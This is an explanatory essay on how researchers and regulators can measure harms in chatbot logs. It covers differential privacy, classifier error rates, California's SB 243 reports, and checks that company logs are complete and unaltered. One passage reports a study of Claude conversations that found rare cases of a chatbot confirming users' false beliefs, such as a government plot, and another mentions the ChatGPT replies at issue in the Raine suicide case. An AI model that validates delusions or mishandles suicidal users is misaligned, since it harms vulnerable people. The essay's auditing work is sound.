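Under differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.1, a count of 1,500 suicidal users among a million would typically be off by about 14, which hardly affects the estimated rate. But if a family asked whether ChatGPT had given one particular reply, the true count would be 0 or 1, and noise of 14 would hide the answer. Raising epsilon to 5 would make the answer fairly clear but would remove most of the privacy protection. Differential privacy therefore can't confirm an incident when it is working properly, because it guarantees that nobody can tell whether any one record is in the data.

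Every new question also weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, so ten questions at 0.1 each weaken the protection as much as one question at 1. A company that offers this kind of access has to limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer.

### Urania and SHIP

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, applies this guarantee to chatbot conversations. Its method groups conversations using a clustering algorithm that adds noise, then drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the program adds noise to the keyword counts. In a separate request, the model turns the most common keywords into a summary. That request doesn't include the conversations, so instructions hidden in a chat can't make the model repeat someone's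 diagnosis in the summary.

The method loses detail, especially at stricter settings. At the loosest setting, the summaries covered 72% of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio, but at the strictest they covered only 8%. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically loses some kinds of conversation but can't tell which. Conversations about unusual harms seem likely to be among them.

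Even the strictest setting was fairly loose. Its epsilons for clustering, counting and choosing the keywords add up to about 5, the weakest level in the table above. The guarantee also covers one conversation rather than everything a person wrote. If a user has 20 conversations in the data, the epsilon for that user is 20 times larger, which means much weaker protection. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every day for months would get almost no formal protection. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

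Google has continued to develop the approach. Its study of AI-generated images, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), uses Urania as one of its methods. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that starts with the analysts' questions, sorts conversations into categories relevant to them, and releases an artificial table with similar statistics.

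An artificial table could help answer questions that combine two facts, such as how often users who mentioned suicide received a crisis line number. On WildChat, Chen and colleagues found that SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method on questions with definite answers. It still handled long sequences of changing topics poorly, so a slow shift from homework to suicidal thoughts, as alleged in the Raine case, might be hard to detect.

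### Sending the question to the data

In Sentinel, the drug-safety system of the US Food and Drug Administration, hospitals and insurers convert their records to a common format. A coordinating centre sends them all the same program, each runs it on its own computers, and the centre combines the totals they return. If a result depends on a diagnosis code, the participants can check a sample of medical charts to see whether the code was right.

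Nicholas suggested that AI companies could run queries for researchers in a similar way. The Center for Humane Technology proposes that they share one system, which would first require them to agree on what to count. One user may keep a single conversation going for months while another starts a new one every day, so rates per conversation wouldn't be comparable. Each company also has its own rules for safety flags, so an outside body would need to supply the classifier as well as the question. Otherwise, differences between the totals might only reflect differences between the classifiers.

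A chatbot version would also need an equivalent of the medical charts. Users could agree in advance to let an independent reviewer read their conversations and compare them with the classifier's labels. Volunteers may write differently from other users, so the error rate would still be somewhat uncertain. But without such a check, every company could count the labelled conversations exactly even if the labels were wrong.

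### What the companies have counted

Three company studies have produced most of the public figures on emotional or psychological risks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports joint work by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). OpenAI published estimates of suicidal and psychotic symptoms in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio in *Who's in Charge?* to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

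| Study | Sample | Classifier | Validation | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT | Over 3 million ChatGPT conversations | 25 automatic classifiers for emotional cues | A small set of internal examples; comparison with a survey | The published prompts, on other conversations |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly ChatGPT users; sample size not given | Internal definitions reviewed by clinicians | No error rates for the prevalence estimates | Very little |
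| Anthropic, January 2026 | 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen, Claude Opus 4.5 to rate | Human ratings of a test set | The published prompts, on other conversations |

Phang and colleagues found that most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, while a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for three months by linking the classifier's labels to internal account numbers, which let them study changes over time without anyone reading the conversations.

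They also surveyed 4,076 users and ran a 28-day trial with 981 people. In both parts of the study, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence. The trial assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT and different tasks but didn't control how long they used it. It therefore can't show that heavy use caused the dependence, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures measure users' distress but don't show how much of it ChatGPT caused, since many of these people would have been unwell without it.

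The company also said it had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide by 65%, without saying what the rate was. That could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would mean very different numbers of people receiving a bad answer. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so even reading the full text doesn't always settle whether a reply was acceptable.

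Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Such a risk would arise if Claude confirmed a user's belief in a government plot against them. The user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300 conversations. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship.

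The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a classifier could rate many moderate cases as severe and still pass this test. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues call their estimates of actual harm a likely lower bound, because users may never return to describe what happened. Missed cases do lower the estimates, but false alarms could raise them.

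### Why most flags can be wrong

When a harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, are at risk. A classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 1,350 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it clears 99% of the other users and wrongly flags the remaining 9,985. It flags about 11,300 people in total, of whom only 12% are at risk.

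| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | About 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | About 100 | 93% |

At 99% specificity, the classifier reports a rate of 1.13%, more than seven times the true one. Researchers can correct for this if they know the classifier's error rates:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

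With the figures above, the formula gives 0.15%. But the same number of flags implies a true rate of 0.04% if the specificity is 98.9%, and 0.26% if it is 99.1%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity can therefore make the estimate almost four times too high or little more than half the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges the problem by comparing its estimates to tests for rare diseases, but doesn't say whether it corrected the 0.15% for false alarms.

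To be reasonably sure that specificity is at least 99.99%, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 unaffected users and find no false alarms. Reading the conversations of a random sample of flagged users is more practical. If reviewers sample 400 of these users and confirm 12%, they can estimate that about 1,000 to 1,700 of the 11,300 flags are true cases.

Missed cases are harder to find. In this example, 150 of the almost 989,000 users the classifier doesn't flag are missed cases, so a reviewer would have to check about 6,600 of those users to find one. Reviewers could look first at conversations that scored just below the threshold, but they would still miss people who express despair in ways the classifier doesn't recognise.

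The correction works only for totals. It can't show which of the 11,300 people are at risk, so a company that acted on the flag alone, for instance by calling the police, would be wrong about 88% of them.

### Counts required by law

Companies published most of these figures voluntarily. Nicholas warns that voluntary transparency reports can be vague about their methods and serve the company's interests. A company could also stop publishing a figure once it starts to rise.

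SB 243, a California law passed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to count how often they refer users to a crisis service. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. From 1 July 2027, operators must report the previous calendar year's total to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, which they must measure using evidence-based methods. The reports can't contain personal information, and the office must publish data from them.

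The number of referrals will be difficult to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the chatbot has become better at noticing them or because the product has grown. It also counts referrals rather than people, so by OpenAI's count, Adam Raine alone could have added more than 100 to a total that looks like evidence of good practice. The number of referrals also excludes occasions when a chatbot should have offered help and didn't.

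A more useful report would give the number of active users, how many the company's classifier flagged for suicidal thoughts, and how many of those received a suitable response. It would also give the classifier's error rates, measured by an independent reviewer on a random sample. If companies all used the same definitions, regulators could then compare them without collecting anyone's conversations.

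## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

Even an accurate classifier gives the wrong rate if the company runs it on an incomplete set of conversations. Experts who read a court sample and families who read one person's log are also limited to what the company gives them. To check whether the records are complete, they need evidence from another source, such as a copy the user kept or a figure the company published for another purpose.

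### Half of Facebook's American users

Facebook gave academics data on how people interacted with links through a research group called Social Science One, but the data omitted about half of its US users. In September 2021, The New York Times reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the data covered only users who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had been publishing studies based on it for two years.

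Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the data with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August, according to Engadget. Facebook blamed a "technical error" and said the data on users in other countries was accurate.

Facebook had told the academics that the data excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen and colleagues (2022) explain that they had published an analysis of the resulting bias only weeks before the announcement. They could allow for this exclusion because they knew about it, but nothing in the data showed that half of the users were missing. To find out how the error affected their results, they accepted an invitation from Facebook's academic partnership team, so they again had to rely on the company.

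One careless filter could cause a similar error in chat logs. If a company exported only the chats of users who had memory switched on, every file would open normally and every conversation would look complete, even though all other users' chats were missing.

### The replaced ChatGPT logs

OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations in the copyright case at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excluded temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise customers' chats.

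The publishers say that OpenAI then replaced some of the selected logs with others. In their sanctions motion, News Plaintiffs blame most of the replacements on the deletions that the two sides were already fighting over, and the rest on what OpenAI called a "processing error". Their percentages don't quite add up:

| Logs replaced | The publishers' figures | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| After deletion | "Over a million", or 5% | 5% if the number was 1 million |
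| After the processing error | 731,402, rounded up to "another 5%" | 3.7% |
| Total | "Over two million", or 10% | 8.7%, or about 1.73 million |

The total would reach two million only if deletion accounted for nearly 1.27 million logs, or 6.3% of the sample rather than 5%. The most reliable of these figures is 731,402, because it comes from an email by OpenAI's lawyer.

Replacing a lost log with another keeps the total at 20 million but doesn't restore the evidence in the lost one. The publishers expected to find much of the copying in conversations where ChatGPT fetched live web pages, and they say the final sample contains too few of these. The public version of their motion blacks out the expert's figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the distortion is.

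For a rare harm, losing 8.7% of the logs could matter a great deal. Suppose 0.1% of the surviving original logs contain a dangerous reply. If the lost logs were typical, the true rate would also be 0.1%, but if they were ten times as likely to contain such a reply, it would be about 0.18%. Researchers who have only the surviving logs and the substitutes can't tell which is true.

OpenAI's public answers have been general. In January 2026, a spokesperson accused the Times of "misrepresenting how our technology actually works", according to the New York Daily News story *Newspapers seek sanctions over allegations OpenAI deleted key evidence* (2026). MLex's and Mealey's short summaries of OpenAI's August reply to the sanctions motion don't mention the replaced logs. In its chronology of the case, OpenAI says that it complied with the order to produce the sample, but doesn't mention the replaced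 logs either. In March, Judge Wang put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The deletions could have an ordinary cause, such as users erasing old chats after OpenAI selected them. Losing those chats might still have breached the preservation order, but it wouldn't mean anyone had singled out damaging logs. To avoid this uncertainty, a company should mark each missing chat with the date and reason for its loss, and supply any substitutes in a separate file.

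### Comparing two copies of the same log

For a single incident, the best check is to compare the company's copy with an export that the user or family downloaded. Software can match the two by conversation ID, message order and time, then list all the differences, many of which will have innocent explanations.

| Difference | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask the company for |
|---|---|---|
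| A conversation appears only in the export | The user deleted it after downloading the file | The date of the deletion |
| A conversation appears only in the company's copy | It took place after the export | The date it began |
| The wording differs | One copy shows a reply that the user asked ChatGPT to rewrite | Every version of the reply |
| The times differ | The copies use different time zones | The original timestamps |

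An official export leaves out safety scores and staff notes, so this comparison can't show whether the company has supplied all of them. It is also weaker if the family downloads the export after the dispute begins, because both copies then come from the company's servers at about the same time and would match even if someone had altered the stored conversation beforehand. An older export, a screenshot or a reply that the user emailed to a friend is more independent.

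Investigators also have to look for other accounts the user had. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first, so a complete log of one account could have left out the other. A family can search the user's inboxes for sign-up messages and receipts, and check the saved passwords on every device. The company can search by phone number, payment card and device. A search by device may find a brother's account on a shared tablet, so someone outside the research team should confirm whose account it is before anyone opens the chats.

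### How many known conversations to check

For a large collection, researchers can assemble conversations that they know took place and see whether the company's records include them. Some can come from donors. Researchers can create others by opening test accounts, holding conversations and keeping their own copies. If a share *p* of all conversations is missing at random, the chance that at least one of *n* known conversations will be missing is:

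chance of finding the gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5% missing and 60 known conversations, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Smaller gaps need many more conversations:

| Share of conversations missing | Known conversations needed for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If researchers look for 3,000 known conversations in the company's records and find them all, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of all conversations are missing. If they look for 60 and 3 are missing, the best estimate of the overall loss is 5%, but the true figure could be from about 1% to 14%.

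These figures assume that the company loses each conversation independently, but a fault may delete whole accounts. If 5% of accounts are missing, checking 60 conversations from a single account has a 5% chance of revealing the loss, while checking one conversation from each of 60 accounts has a 95% chance. Test accounts should therefore cover different countries, subscription plans, devices and months.

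Looking for known conversations works on a company's full records but poorly on a small sample. If a sample contains one conversation in a thousand, researchers would have to plant 60,000 conversations to expect 60 in the sample. It would be easier to check that the known conversations are on the company's full list and then have an outsider draw the sample from that list.

The staff who prepare the data must not know which accounts are tests. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers accuse OpenAI of keeping data from accounts mentioned in their complaints while deleting other people's. If that is right, a check using those accounts would have found nothing missing. But secret test accounts may break the company's terms of service, and a convincing conversation about suicide or violence could prompt a report to the police. A regulator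 could authorise the test and arrange for one senior person at the company to know about it.

### Comparing the totals

A company records its activity in several places, and the totals should roughly agree. It charges outside developers by the amount of text its models process, so the logs from a developer's app should contain about as much text as the company billed for. Billing records for a flat ChatGPT subscription are less useful because they show that someone had an account but not how much they wrote. A user's phone may show two hours of screen time in the ChatGPT app on an evening when the company's log is empty.

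Researchers should ask for the number of conversations created, deleted and supplied each day for each product, because an annual total can hide a week in which many records went missing. Belanger reports that the publishers pointed to two spikes in mass deletion, which OpenAI attributed to "technical issues". The publishers also pointed to the loss of about a third of user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. They say OpenAI responded that there had been unusually few conversations just before New Year's Day. Daily counts of new and deleted chats would help to test that explanation.

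In December 2025, OpenAI delivered a heavily redacted sample of chat logs. Judge Wang had ordered 20 million logs, but at a hearing about the sample the next month, she referred to 15.4 million. The other 4.6 million may have contained nothing to redact, but a table of counts would have shown whether that was the reason.

Matching totals don't prove that the records are complete, because a company could replace some logs with an equal number of others. The company also supplies the traffic records, unless they come from an auditor or a user's phone.

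### Why random checks miss deliberate omissions

Someone who wanted to hide evidence would remove the few conversations that mattered and leave the rest alone. If only 1,200 conversations in a collection of 20 million were relevant, removing them would destroy all the evidence, but a check of 3,000 random conversations would have only about a 16% chance of finding a gap. If only 200 were relevant, the chance would be 3%.

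Users can cause the same problem without any dishonesty by the company, by deleting their most revealing chats.

Researchers are more likely to detect missing records if they check the kind of conversation they suspect was removed. If a company has removed 30% of the chats in which its chatbot encouraged self-harm, checking for nine known chats of that kind gives a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. These chats would have to come from donors who haven't sued or spoken to the press, because the company might take special care with the accounts of those who have.

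Another approach is to compare the records that might be lost with those that remain. In the copyright case *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, a court protocol called for a test sample and a control sample of five million rows each. OpenAI had to try to anonymise both and then search the users' prompts for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall". In a harm investigation, an outside body could choose search terms connected with suicide, medication or secrecy. Such a search would miss many relevant chats, but a large difference between the samples would still suggest that deletion was changing the evidence.

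None of these methods can rule out that a company carefully chose which records to leave out. Investigators may learn of such an omission only from a former employee, or from a user who donated a conversation that is missing from the company's records. They should also ask a named executive to sign a statement describing what the company searched, what it excluded and why, so that someone is accountable if the statement is false.

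### Publishing hashes when conversations take place

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one comma produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly create another file with the same fingerprint as the original.

A company could use hashes to make later changes visible:

1. Each night, it calculates a hash for every new conversation, and for every old one that has gained messages.
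2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains.
3. It publishes that value, and outside organisations keep copies so that the company can't quietly replace it.
4. When an investigator later receives a conversation, the company also supplies the few hashes needed to recalculate the published value.
5. If the result matches, the conversation is the same as it was that night.

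Even with a billion conversations, the investigator would need only about 30 additional hashes. Web browsers rely on similarly built public logs to catch fraudulent security certificates.

The company should add a long random number to each conversation before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that a user had sent a particular short message could hash that message and look for a match. If the user deletes the chat, the company can erase both the text and the random number. The remaining hash shows only that a conversation existed, so researchers can still tell that it was deleted or replaced.

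A hash can't prove that the text was genuine when the company hashed it, or that the company included every conversation. It also can't identify the person who was typing or recover a deleted chat. The company could reduce the risk of omissions by giving users a receipt with the hash of each conversation. A family that found a receipt with no match in the published record would know that the record was incomplete.

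Hashes would also have helped with the replaced logs. If OpenAI had published a hash of the list of selected conversations before retrieving them, the publishers could later have checked the full list against it and counted every substitution themselves.

### An intermediary who holds the key

All these checks conflict with de-identification. To find a donor's conversation in a company's data, someone has to know which account was the donor's, and de-identification removes that information. It also changes the text, so a de-identified conversation no longer matches its published hash.

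In the copyright case, OpenAI replaced the ID numbers of the 20 million conversations with hashes, and the publishers complained that this made the logs much harder to work through. The change helps protect privacy, because a conversation's original ID could link it to a user's account. But it also stops an investigator from looking up a conversation by the ID in a donor's export.

A trusted intermediary can do the matching without giving the researchers anyone's identity. This could be a university data archive or an expert appointed by a court, but not a contractor whom the company can dismiss. For a large collection, the process could work like this:

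1. The company gives the researchers de-identified conversations with new ID numbers. It gives the intermediary the key, a table that matches the new numbers to the original accounts and conversations.
2. Donors send their exports to the intermediary, who adds some invented conversation IDs as a control.
3. The intermediary looks up every ID in the key. If the invented ones appear to match, something is wrong with the procedure.
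4. For each real match, the company sends the original text to the intermediary, whose software compares it with the export and checks any published hash.
5. The intermediary tells the researchers only the totals, such as "57 of 60 present, one of them altered".

The company shouldn't learn which conversations the intermediary is checking until it has handed over the key and the de-identified data. Otherwise, it could restore only those conversations and leave others missing. The intermediary can also mix the donors' IDs with randomly chosen ones when requesting original text, though it would then receive private conversations from people who never volunteered. Software could limit the intrusion by discarding those conversations before anyone reads them.

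The key could expose everyone in the collection if it leaked or a court ordered the intermediary to hand it over. The intermediary should therefore destroy it on a date the parties agree in advance. No more donors can be matched after that, so the researchers need to finish their checks first.

The intermediary who prepares the de-identified version of one person's log can sign a record containing the hashes of both the original and the edited text. A later reader could then confirm that nobody had changed the edited version since, but would still have to trust the intermediary's edits unless a second person with permission to see the original checked them.
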